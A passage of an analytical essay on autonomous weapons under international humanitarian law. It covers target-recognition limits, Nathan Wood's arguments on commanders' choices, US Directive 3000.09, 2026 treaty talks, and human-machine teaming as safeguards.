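# Human-machine teaming and limits on place as safeguards in the use of autonomous weapons

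## What the law of war asks of an attack and where machine judgement fails

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have relied on such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Armed forces are now developing drones that search for vehicles or people with a camera and recognition software. These drones have made the old question of whether anyone can use autonomous weapons within the law of war more urgent. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. It requires judgements that range from telling a tank from a tractor to deciding whether the likely deaths of bystanders are excessive compared with the military gain. Machines make some of these judgements well, and others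 badly or not at all. Governments, lawyers and engineers have proposed two safeguards to address these weaknesses. One pairs the weapon with a person who makes the judgements it cannot, and the other restricts where, when and against what it may operate.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition above the standard view. The US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, all hold it. The definition of lethal autonomous weapons that government experts agreed in Geneva in 2026 largely follows it. Lundgren and Wood find it too broad for many purposes, since it includes landmines and, read literally, trained attack dogs. Stricter definitions are too narrow. The British defence ministry once reserved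 the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no such weapons. The broad definition serves better here because the legal difficulty comes from the gap between activation and strike, which simple weapons have as much as sophisticated ones.

Two older kinds of autonomous weapon do not depend on artificial intelligence. A ship's close-in defence system measures the speed and heading of approaching objects and fires at those that move like missiles. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radio emissions of a radar station. Newer examples include some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until their sensors find a target. These drones may carry software trained on labelled pictures to recognise tanks.

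A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its operator picks the target and decides when to fire. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far a person took part in a given attack. Decision-support systems are also different, because the software proposes targets or estimates harm while people order the attack. Steering itself, or locking on to a target that a person has already chosen, does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense either.

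Once activated, an autonomous weapon fires when its software finds a close enough match between its sensor readings and its target profile, the set of readings it treats as a target. Someone stores this profile before activation, and it may consist of a shape, a heat or radar signature, a sound, a speed or a direction of travel. In an older weapon, the profile is a short list of thresholds that an engineer can read. In a drone with image recognition, much of the profile lies in the numerical weights of a neural network, and nobody can simply read off which features of a picture the network responds to.

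The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will strike, and probably will not know in advance what that object will be or when and where the strike will happen. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) and the study of the same title by the Stockholm peace researchers Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) both treat this as the feature that matters most for the law. It also allows false matches, in which a protected person or object fits the target profile. These can occur even when the weapon works as designed. For example, some anti-tank weapons detect the sound or ground vibration of heavy vehicles, and may destroy a bulldozer because it can produce both.

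### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules govern an attack. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or people out of the fight. Article 48 sets out this rule, and Article 51 applies it to civilians, who are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective. Article 41 protects soldiers who have surrendered, are in enemy hands, or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they do not commit a hostile act or try to escape. A gunner may fire on a tank but not on a farmer driving past it, and he must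 stop firing at a tank crewman who climbs out with his hands up.

The proportionality rule, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An army supply truck is a lawful target, but a commander who expects that bombing it would bring down the apartment block next door must not attack it except in extraordinary circumstances.

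Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions in attack, which means doing everything feasible to verify targets and reduce harm to civilians. They must choose weapons and methods with that aim, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm excessive. For example, if commuters use a bridge by day and only army convoys use it by night, the commander must wait until night to destroy it, provided that doing so serves the military purpose equally well.

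All three duties fall on people. Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an autonomous weapon, like a rifle, can neither obey nor break the law. The ICRC, which wants new prohibitions, and the philosopher Wood (2026), who defends many uses of autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, agree on this. In Wood's view, an autonomous weapon executes a process on behalf of the person who deployed it and does not itself attack in the legal sense.

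The commander, meaning the person who decides to use an autonomous weapon and answers for that decision, has to judge its targets before any specific target has been identified, whereas a rifleman judges a target as he aims. In the ICRC's reading, each strike is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. Courts and reviewers would assess that decision on the information reasonably available at the time, but the commander still has to take into account what the machine can and cannot tell apart.

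States disagree about how much of this work a machine may take over. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of the law. On the first, only effects count, so an army may use any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results. On the second, the law also requires people to make the evaluations, so some delegation is unlawful however well the machine performs. Even on the first reading, a commander needs to know how well the machine performs, which varies greatly from one judgement to the next.

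### From recognising a tank to weighing lives

How hard a judgement is for a machine depends largely on how much of the answer lies in what a sensor can measure.

A tank is the easiest case. It has a distinctive shape, heat and radar signature, and it is a military objective by nature, so its lawfulness as a target seldom changes between activation and strike. A hotel that houses troops for a week is a target only for that week, but its outline stays the same when they leave. The ICRC gives a similar contrast. A weapon triggered by a particular type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship by mistake, whereas one that targets utility trucks used by an army may well strike the same model of truck carrying a fleeing family.

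Recognising a uniform is harder, though still a matter of appearance. Wood holds that machines can already match clothing to an enemy's combat dress. But a uniform is not enough to identify a lawful target, since army medics and chaplains wear uniforms too and are protected, and in many civil wars fighters wear none. The software must then rely on other cues, such as whether a person carries a weapon. Wood imagines a small armed drone that identifies combat dress with high reliability but weapons with only medium reliability. Sent into a headquarters, it mistakes a cleaner's mop for a rifle and a secretary's telephone receiver for a pistol.

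Experts disagree about whether machines can recognise surrender and incapacity. Article 41 protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Wood stresses the word "clearly", arguing that the soldier has to make himself understood and that a machine can learn standard gestures such as laying down arms and raising hands. According to Wood, some existing systems already recognise them. The ICRC replies that no single agreed gesture exists. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. To a sensor, a man putting down his rifle and raising his hands may look like a man about to shoulder it. Wood's argument is fairly strong for standard gestures made in the open and in good light, because people make them to be seen. It is much weaker for the wounded. An unconscious soldier sends no signal, one in agony may wave his arms about, and one with terrible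 injuries may still be shooting and so remain a lawful target. The legal test is whether the attacker should have recognised the person's condition in the circumstances, so more may be expected of an infantryman in a trench than of a pilot overhead. It is much less clear how much is expected of a commander whose drone hovers ten metres away with a good camera.

A civilian who is taking part in the fighting is harder still to recognise, since the same visible act can have different legal meanings. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them, but if he means to help the enemy he loses it for as long as he is taking part. Similarly, a lookout reporting by telephone looks like anyone else making a call. For such places, Wood proposes the cautious rule of treating everybody as a civilian until he uses a weapon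 against one's own forces or against protected people. That would spare most bystanders, but also the lookout. The machine would still have to work out at whom a rifle is pointing and whether the holder is attacking or guarding his house, in countries where households keep rifles for good reason.

Weighing civilian harm against military advantage differs from recognition tasks, such as telling whether a man has surrendered, where there is a fact of the matter and somebody who knew enough could label the picture correctly. Nobody could label a picture "excessive" in the same way, because deaths, injuries and ruined homes share no common unit with military gain, and someone has to decide how much the gain is worth. The gain also depends on matters far beyond the reach of the weapon's sensors. For example, destroying a tank the day before it is due to lead an assault is worth more than destroying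 an identical tank the day after a ceasefire becomes likely. Foreseeable indirect effects also count as harm under the law, such as a hospital losing power because a strike cut the supply.

Software can help with parts of this, such as counting people entering a building or estimating how far a blast will reach. But it cannot determine how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify. In his headquarters example, Wood assumes, for illustration, that destroying the headquarters would justify up to twenty. An engineer could store that number in the weapon and have the software compare it with a head count, but the engineer or commander would then have made the judgement beforehand, about a situation neither had yet seen. Whether the law permits that is one of the questions Boulanin and colleagues leave to states.

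### Why test accuracy may not hold in the field

Recognising vehicles is the easiest task on this scale and has the most published measurements, but even these give reason for caution. A neural network learns whatever separates the categories in its training pictures, which may not be the object itself.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect in radar images, which armed forces value because radar works at night and through cloud. The standard public test, MSTAR, consists of radar images of ten military vehicles. A modern network identified the vehicle correctly 99.1% of the time. Shaya then trained and tested the network on the same images with the middle blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground alone therefore revealed much about which vehicle was in the image,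 and a commander who saw only the 99.1% score could not know this.

The network was much less accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. Shaya trained it on a newer set of forty civilian vehicle types in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on new images from those settings but 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. A network that saw only the vehicle, with the surroundings removed, reached 30.8% in the new scenes, so misleading backgrounds explain only a small part of the loss. Accuracy also depended on the radar's viewing angle. With a fixed and fairly small number of training images, networks scored 83 to 89% at the single angle they had trained on, averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and fell to 26% at 45 degrees.

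The way the network failed is more troubling for a weapon than how often it failed. In a further experiment, Shaya supplied images of thirty vehicle types at the test angle but none of ten other types at that angle. When the gap in angle was 45 degrees, the network recognised only 9.0% of the images of those ten and mislabelled 89.5% as one of the thirty. It did tolerably well on the thirty, so it would have appeared to a user to work. All the vehicles were civilian and no weapon was involved, but a weapon whose library held many images of enemy trucks and few of local farm lorries from above could similarly mistake the lorries for enemy trucks.

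An enemy also deliberately changes how its forces look. Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses under Article 37 of the Protocol. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tests a detector trained on photographs of fifteen types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles but 56.8 on camouflaged ones, on a measure that rewards both the right label and the right position. Adding artificial pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training set raised the second score to 69.9. The drop does not measure danger to civilians, because the photographs were ground-level close-ups with the vehicle in plain view, and the usual mistake was to confuse one military type with another. The results do show that retraining recovers part of the loss for kinds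 of camouflage that the developers thought to imitate. The same artificial pictures lowered the score against multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering that the image generator reproduced poorly, until the team tuned the generator on a few real examples.

Weather and terrain cause similar problems without any enemy effort. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) lists smoke, dust, foliage and changing weather among the conditions a military system must withstand. It cites earlier findings that even CLIP, a comparatively robust family of image-recognition models, loses much of its accuracy under some disturbances. For vehicles seen from the air, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) names street layout, lighting and camera angle among the causes of lost accuracy in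 a new area. Its remedy is to generate training images suited to the new area, which requires someone to know that area. This improved on detectors trained only on the old area by 4 to 23%.

Some systems lose more accuracy than others. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors that look for landmines lying on the surface and found that all of them became less accurate outside their training conditions, some far more than others, and that design seemed to matter more than size. In *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026), three of the four best-represented vehicle classes kept a score of at least 0.90 out of 1 on pictures from an unfamiliar source. Minivans dropped from 0.91 to 0.72, mostly because the software declined to answer in 25.0% of cases, up from 2.4%. This is encouraging, because a weapon should also hold back when it is unsure.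 Designers can evidently build in this behaviour, but nobody had disguised the minivans to deceive the software, as an enemy might disguise a military target, and Shaya's network gave wrong names when it should have declined to answer.

A detector can mistake civilians for fighters however clear its images are. If it learned in one war that people carrying rifles are fighters, it may recognise rifles perfectly in a second war where shepherds carry them, and wrongly classify the shepherds as fighters. The share of strikes that hit civilians also depends on how many civilian vehicles there are for each real target. Suppose a weapon correctly identifies 95% of tanks, mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and attacks everything it identifies as a tank. In an area with ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles, about one strike in a hundred would hit a civilian vehicle. With ten tanks and a thousand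 civilian vehicles, more than half would. These figures are invented, but a commander using any detector would face the same problem and could not predict the share of wrong strikes in a particular area from the test error rate alone.

### Two safeguards

In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine divide the tasks of an attack. The machine might search for vehicles while a person judges whether a crew is surrendering or whether the strike is worth the harm to civilians. The division may also depend on conditions, and Shaya suggests that a recognition system pass an image to a human analyst whenever the viewing angle is far from any in its library. The system can calculate that difference without having to determine whether its identification is correct. Teaming assumes that the commander understands the weapon well enough to know which judgements to keep for a person, and can give that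 person the time and information to make them.

A limit on place is a boundary set before activation, outside which the weapon may not attack. Its purpose is to keep the weapon where the hard judgements are unlikely to arise, such as a stretch of open sea or a desert road that civilians have left. Commanders can combine it with limits on time and on types of target. It depends on the commander being able to find out who and what is inside the boundary, knowing how the weapon will respond to them, and having good grounds to expect that neither will change much before the weapon stops operating.

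## The case for leaving the choice of place and mission to the commander

A limit on place can come from a treaty, from national policy or from the officer who plans the attack. Some lawyers, soldiers and governments think existing law already constrains the officer enough. The law requires the officer to keep an autonomous weapon away from any place where it would do excessive harm, so they think a treaty with fixed limits would add little and might rule out attacks that spare civilians. The philosopher Nathan Wood makes a full case for this view in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*.

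### Rules about attacks, not weapons

Wood answers critics such as Human Rights Watch, who argue that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and that using them therefore breaks the rule of distinction. He grants that many of these weapons recognise people and objects imperfectly, but argues that this does not make them illegal, because the rule binds the people who attack. Rifles, grenades and bombs are lawful weapons even though they cannot tell a soldier from a civilian at all, and the person using them must make that distinction.

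The law prohibits as indiscriminate any weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as Additional Protocol I requires. A weapon that a commander can confine to one tank column or one building passes this test even if it recognises targets badly. Whether an attack with it is lawful then depends on the circumstances. The commander has to ask whether civilians are likely to be present, how many the weapon will mistake for targets, whether another weapon would harm fewer of them, and whether the harm is excessive for the military gain.

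Wood cites an early version of this argument by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, whose 2012 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* replied to a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban. Wood says critics were careful for a time afterwards to separate objections to a weapon from objections to a particular use of it, citing a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings. He complains that within a few years critics were conflating the two again.

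Some critics object that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable, so no commander could direct them properly. Wood replies that this is true at most of weapons that keep learning or have similar abilities, and that most existing autonomous weapons are much simpler. Other autonomous weapons need to be predictable enough for the mission, and less predictable ones can lawfully be used for fewer missions.

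Wood does accept one constraint that bears on design. Article 40 prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. He infers that an autonomous weapon used against people needs at least a minimal ability to recognise those who are out of the fight. If it lacks that ability, the commander must use it in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike after which it cannot go on to kill the wounded.

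### Uniformed armies and wars among civilians

How much this argument permits depends on the kind of war. Wood contrasts wars between uniformed armies with wars in which fighters look like civilians. He calls the first kind "international" and the second "non-international" armed conflict, but admits that these legal terms fit only roughly. The Second World War was an international conflict, for instance, but civilians in some regions took up arms in large numbers.

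When uniformed armies fight, much of their effort goes into destroying equipment, and most autonomous weapons now in use or development are for that purpose. Identifying a tank, a fighter jet or an ammunition depot mainly requires recognising an object. The commander must still consider who is nearby, but seldom has to guess at anyone's status.

Wood illustrates the remaining difficulty with an anti-tank weapon used in an area with heavy construction vehicles. He accepts that the weapon may destroy some of them, but in his view this doesn't make the weapon unlawful. He thinks the attack may also be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, the commander has no more discriminating weapon, and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. If any of these conditions isn't met, using the weapon there may be illegal.

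If the invented tank-hunting weapon described earlier were released among ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles, it would hit about ten of each. On Wood's argument, the attack could be lawful if the tanks were about to break through to a city and shelling the same roads would kill more people. It would almost certainly be unlawful if the tanks were sitting in reserve, because the commander could wait for the traffic to clear. Critics would call the weapon indiscriminate in either case, because half its strikes would go wrong.

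Commanders have much less freedom to use autonomous weapons in wars among civilians. Wood bases his cautious rule, under which the weapon holds its fire until a person uses violence, on Article 50, which gives people of doubtful status the protection of civilians. He points out that human soldiers facing people without uniforms must often hold their fire too. This caution is a military disadvantage, because members of an organised armed group who have a continuing combat role are lawful targets even when they are not fighting, and the weapon would have to hold its fire against most of them. If a weapon cannot detect whether someone is pointing a rifle at friendly troops, the commander should not send it to such a place.

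Wood thus accepts limits on place. He writes that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area could gravely endanger large areas. He disagrees with supporters of a treaty about who should set those limits, and thinks nobody can set them well before knowing the mission.

### A bomb or a drone

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Most of the people inside are soldiers, but five to ten civilians usually work there, and the office building next door holds a few dozen workers during office hours. Wood assumes the headquarters is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the headquarters and pose a small risk to the offices. The attacker also has the small armed drone that confuses mops with rifles and telephone receivers with pistols. Wood expects the drone to kill all the soldiers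 and, by mistake, three to five civilians.

Proportionality permits both attacks, since ten deaths and five deaths are both below twenty. But the rule on precautions also requires the attacker to choose the less harmful weapon if that is feasible. The drone would kill about half as many civilians as the bomb, and if the commander confines it tightly to the headquarters, it also removes the risk to the office workers. Wood therefore considers a commander who has the drone legally obliged to use it, unless the army has a pressing enough need to keep it for another mission.

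The drone in this example is very bad at telling civilians from soldiers. If it kills three civilians when five are present and five when ten are present, it shoots at least half of those present, but it still does less harm than a bomb that kills all of them.

The example is less convincing in assuming that the commander has only two options. The drone finds the soldiers by their combat dress, and its mistakes come from its poorer ability to recognise weapons. If the commander could set it to fire only at people in combat dress, it would apparently kill nearly all the same soldiers and far fewer civilians, and the rule on precautions would then require that setting. If the cleaners go home at six and the officers stay until eight, the same rule would require him to wait. This supports Wood's general approach, in which what is lawful depends on the details of each mission. A commander therefore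 also has to understand the drone's software well enough to know where its mistakes come from.

Soldiers who surrender raise another difficulty. A bomb kills everyone at once, but a drone moving from room to room would meet people with their hands up and people it had already wounded. Because it fires many times, it would need the minimal ability to recognise them that Wood infers from Article 40, and being able to recognise combat dress and weapons would not be enough.

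### Does the drone attack civilians?

Wood considers the objection that the two weapons kill civilians in legally different ways. The bomb kills a secretary because she is inside a military objective, so her death is incidental, and the law limits incidental deaths through proportionality. The drone picks her out, classifies her as a target and shoots her. The law prohibits making civilians the object of attack however few they are, so on this view the drone's lower death toll is no defence.

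Wood answers that nobody has directed an attack at a civilian. At launch, the commander directed the drone at a headquarters, which is a lawful target. If it were an offence to launch a weapon that cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers, using the bomb would be a worse one, because it cannot tell them apart at all. When the drone fires at the secretary, the commander's intention is still the same as it would have been with the bomb, which is to put the headquarters out of action while knowing that some civilians will die. The drone cannot have broken the law either, because it is not an agent.

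This is a good answer to the claim that expecting mistakes is enough to make an attack unlawful. An officer who sent infantry to storm the headquarters would also expect them to shoot some civilians in dark corridors, and few people would call the raid an attack on civilians. But each infantryman has a duty to judge the person in front of him before he fires, and nobody makes that judgement once the drone is inside the building.

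The comparison with the bomb also leaves out the difference in what the two weapons hit. The bomb destroys the building, which is itself a military objective. A small drone with a gun cannot destroy the building and can disable the headquarters only by shooting the people in it. In practice, directing the drone at the headquarters means directing it at whoever inside fits its target profile, and the commander knows that some of those people will be civilians.

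Whether the drone is lawful therefore depends largely on what counts as one attack. Wood treats the whole mission as a single attack on the headquarters, with the civilian deaths as incidental harm. On the ICRC's reading, every strike has to be lawful, and a commander who expects three to five of them to hit civilians can hardly be satisfied of that. The drone would then probably be unlawful while the deadlier bomb remained lawful, which is an awkward result for rules meant to protect civilians. Treating the bomb as unlawful too would avoid this result. According to Wood, some scholars and the International Criminal Court would do so, because the attacker takes it as given that destroying the building will kill the civilians inside. He rejects that view because an enemy could then protect any target by putting hostages in it.

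Wood's reply is persuasive when the attacker would otherwise drop the bomb, because the drone then saves lives. It is weaker when the only alternative to the drone is not attacking. Using a target profile that selects civilians then needs a different justification, because the drone isn't saving them from a deadlier weapon.

### What the commander has to know in advance

In Wood's hypothetical case, the commander knows that the drone will kill three to five civilians, but a real commander would have to find this out. Wood's argument depends on weapons functioning reliably and on commanders being able to make "reasonable and defensible assessments" of the effects of using them. He lists what commanders should ask about each weapon: what it does reliably, what it does poorly, what technical and user-imposed limits it has, and whether, when and why it is likely to hit civilians or other unlawful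 targets.

In the headquarters example, the commander could be badly wrong about the drone and still do no more harm than the bomb would. Even if the drone shot every civilian in the building, it would kill no more than ten. The boundary and the number of people inside it limit the harm, whatever the drone's error rate. The commander only has to be sure that the drone will stay inside and that the head count is right. This is a strong argument for tight limits on place, since they reduce how much a commander needs to know about the machine.

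The ceiling does not help once it exceeds the harm the target would justify. Suppose forty civilians work in the headquarters and twenty deaths is still the most the attack could justify. The bomb is now unlawful. Using a drone that shoots one civilian in ten would kill about four and could be lawful, but using one that shoots six in ten would kill about twenty-four and would be unlawful. The commander cannot know which case he is in without a trustworthy error rate for that kind of building and those kinds of people. The anti-tank weapon over a busy district presents the same problem, because the area contains far more civilian vehicles than any attack could justify destroying. Test results may badly mislead him, since accuracy can collapse in unfamiliar surroundings, as it did for Shaya's radar network.

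A commander who relied in good faith on a misleading test report might escape blame, since courts consider only the information he could reasonably have had. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, named for a German general tried after the Second World War. By itself, the rule could give armies a reason to test less, since commanders would then have less information to answer for. Wood replies that a weapon's limitations excuse nobody. They restrict where the commander may use it, and lower confidence in the weapon means fewer lawful missions. A legal argument cannot settle whether commanders under pressure would hold back for lack of data.

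Brennan Deveraux, a researcher at the US Army War College, shares Wood's starting point. He argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He prefers restrictions fitted to each operation over sweeping ones that limit the weapons' usefulness. But he finds that American policy mostly covers how to develop these weapons and gives commanders little guidance on using them. He proposes training and certifying the people who plan attacks with these weapons, and having units complete a checklist that makes them set restrictions for each mission. He would also have the armed forces investigate unintended attacks and share the findings, possibly through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

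Such a database could in time supply the error rates that Wood takes for granted. But it would contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and a drone that loses contact after launch may leave no record of what it hit.

### The American rule on time and area

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive is an internal policy of the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War.

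The Pentagon directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The policy section sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each strike. Before the 2023 revision, according to an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, many people inside the Pentagon mistakenly believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited, while campaigners outside seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

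The directive also contains a limit on place. Testing, training and doctrine must together give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

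Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt armoured vehicles for thirty minutes inside a five-kilometre square. If the time runs out, or if jamming prevents the drone from working out whether it is still inside the square, it has to stop or make a hand-back, which means stopping and leaving the decision to a person. A hand-back requires a working radio link, which jamming may also have cut, so the drone may only be able to stop.

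The clause thus keeps the weapon within the commander's boundary but does not ensure that the boundary is a good one. It sets no maximum area or duration, so a commander could choose a whole province for a week. It also does not require the weapon to respond to the presence of civilians in itself. If a convoy of evacuees drives into the square, the drone is still within its time and area and may continue. It would have to stop only if the developers had included some measurable sign of the change, such as a sudden rise in the number of vehicles, among its other constraints.

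In other respects the Department of Defense leaves its officers less freedom than Wood's argument would. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A similar panel must approve it again before the forces receive it. The main exemptions are for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming equipment such as missiles. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Commanders must also use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. An officer could not decide alone to take a weapon tested and approved for the open sea into a crowded harbour.

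The directive also requires the armed services to provide for monitoring that would show when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests. In principle, this would catch the kind of failure that Shaya measured, but practice may be falling short. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each from a different Pentagon AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show that commanders are using weapons with unknown error rates. But without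 monitoring in the field, nobody would discover that a test result no longer holds.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have it reviewed every year. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), one stated aim was to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

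A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new text sped up deployment, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls for clearer definitions and argues that the rules should also count software as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026) also called for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* on 24 July, when the update was still pending.

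By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign that the department had issued the update, though it may have done so privately. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the standard of human judgement or the clause on time and area has changed.

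The department is meanwhile preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new command. The command is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

Congress may write part of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that includes the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed, the department could no longer drop that standard simply by revising its own policy. But the phrase doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate.

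### Governments that oppose binding rules

The United States, Russia and Turkey all oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, though they have acted differently. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva to consider negotiating such a treaty. Before the meeting began, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations.

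Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and because the convention works by consensus, that was enough to keep the word out of the final report. The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept, while the Russians deliberately dragged out the talks. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia did not withdraw its objections"), which relays that account, adds that the Americans spoke of discussions between Presidents Trump and Xi on the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The Americans still declined a binding treaty. Turkey, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also opposed new binding law and favoured a voluntary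 agreement, while more than a hundred states wanted new law.

Some delegates argued, as Wood does, that existing humanitarian law was enough. A government can also oppose a treaty for other reasons, such as wanting to keep its options open or doubting that its rivals would comply. It can reject a treaty and still bind its own officers, as the United States does through Directive 3000.09.

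## The case for pairing the weapon with a human operator

When a drone enters a headquarters on preset instructions, nobody assesses the people inside before it fires. Human-machine teaming gives that task to a human operator, who sees what the drone's sensors detect and makes the judgements its software makes badly. Supporters expect this to spare civilians whom the drone alone would have hit. That depends on which decisions the operator keeps and whether the drone refers hard cases to the operator in time.

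### What the machine and the operator each do well

A drone can watch a road all night and compare every passing vehicle with its target profile in a fraction of a second, which no soldier could do. Modern armies also collect far more images and signals than their staff can look through. But the profile leaves out much of what determines whether a strike is lawful. An operator who sees a lorry with mattresses tied to its roof and knows that a nearby village emptied that morning will suspect that a family is fleeing. Software won't flag this possibility unless somebody trained it on such cases. The operator may also know enough about the wider battle to weigh the target's value against the harm to people nearby.

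Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system may find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably without ever taking account of civilians nearby. Its good performance can hide this gap. A system that holds back near civilians would attack less often, so it would look less reliable by that measure even though it is more ethical. Teaming lets an army use the reliable system and have a person decide when to hold back.

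People and machines also make different mistakes. Researchers have tricked image-recognition networks into labelling a turtle as a rifle and a school bus as an ostrich, which no operator would do. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, as operators do. If their mistakes are independent, a team can do much better than either partner. To use invented figures, suppose a drone wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles as targets, and an operator wrongly approves 10% of the civilian vehicles on the screen. Together they would strike 0.5% of civilian vehicles. But their mistakes may not be independent, because both may be looking at the same blurred picture, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. If the operator approved half of the wrongly flagged vehicles, the pair would strike 2.5% of civilian vehicles, five times as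 many.

Armed forces have their own reasons for wanting such teams. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, cite reports that Ukraine was losing more than 10,000 drones a month. Armies want large numbers of cheap machines to replace such losses and to keep soldiers out of danger, but an operator steering several by hand would soon be overloaded. More autonomy relieves the operator and keeps the machines working when the enemy jams their radio links. Rickli and colleagues also write that armies still want people involved, both because there are ethical objections to leaving them out and because AI systems are brittle, meaning that they fail in surprising ways and an enemy can deceive them.

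### One attack under three arrangements

Every attack involves roughly the same steps. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it, judge whether it is a lawful target, estimate the harm to civilians, approve the strike, carry it out, and stop it if circumstances change. Suppose a drone searching a valley for armoured vehicles finds one parked beside a farmhouse.

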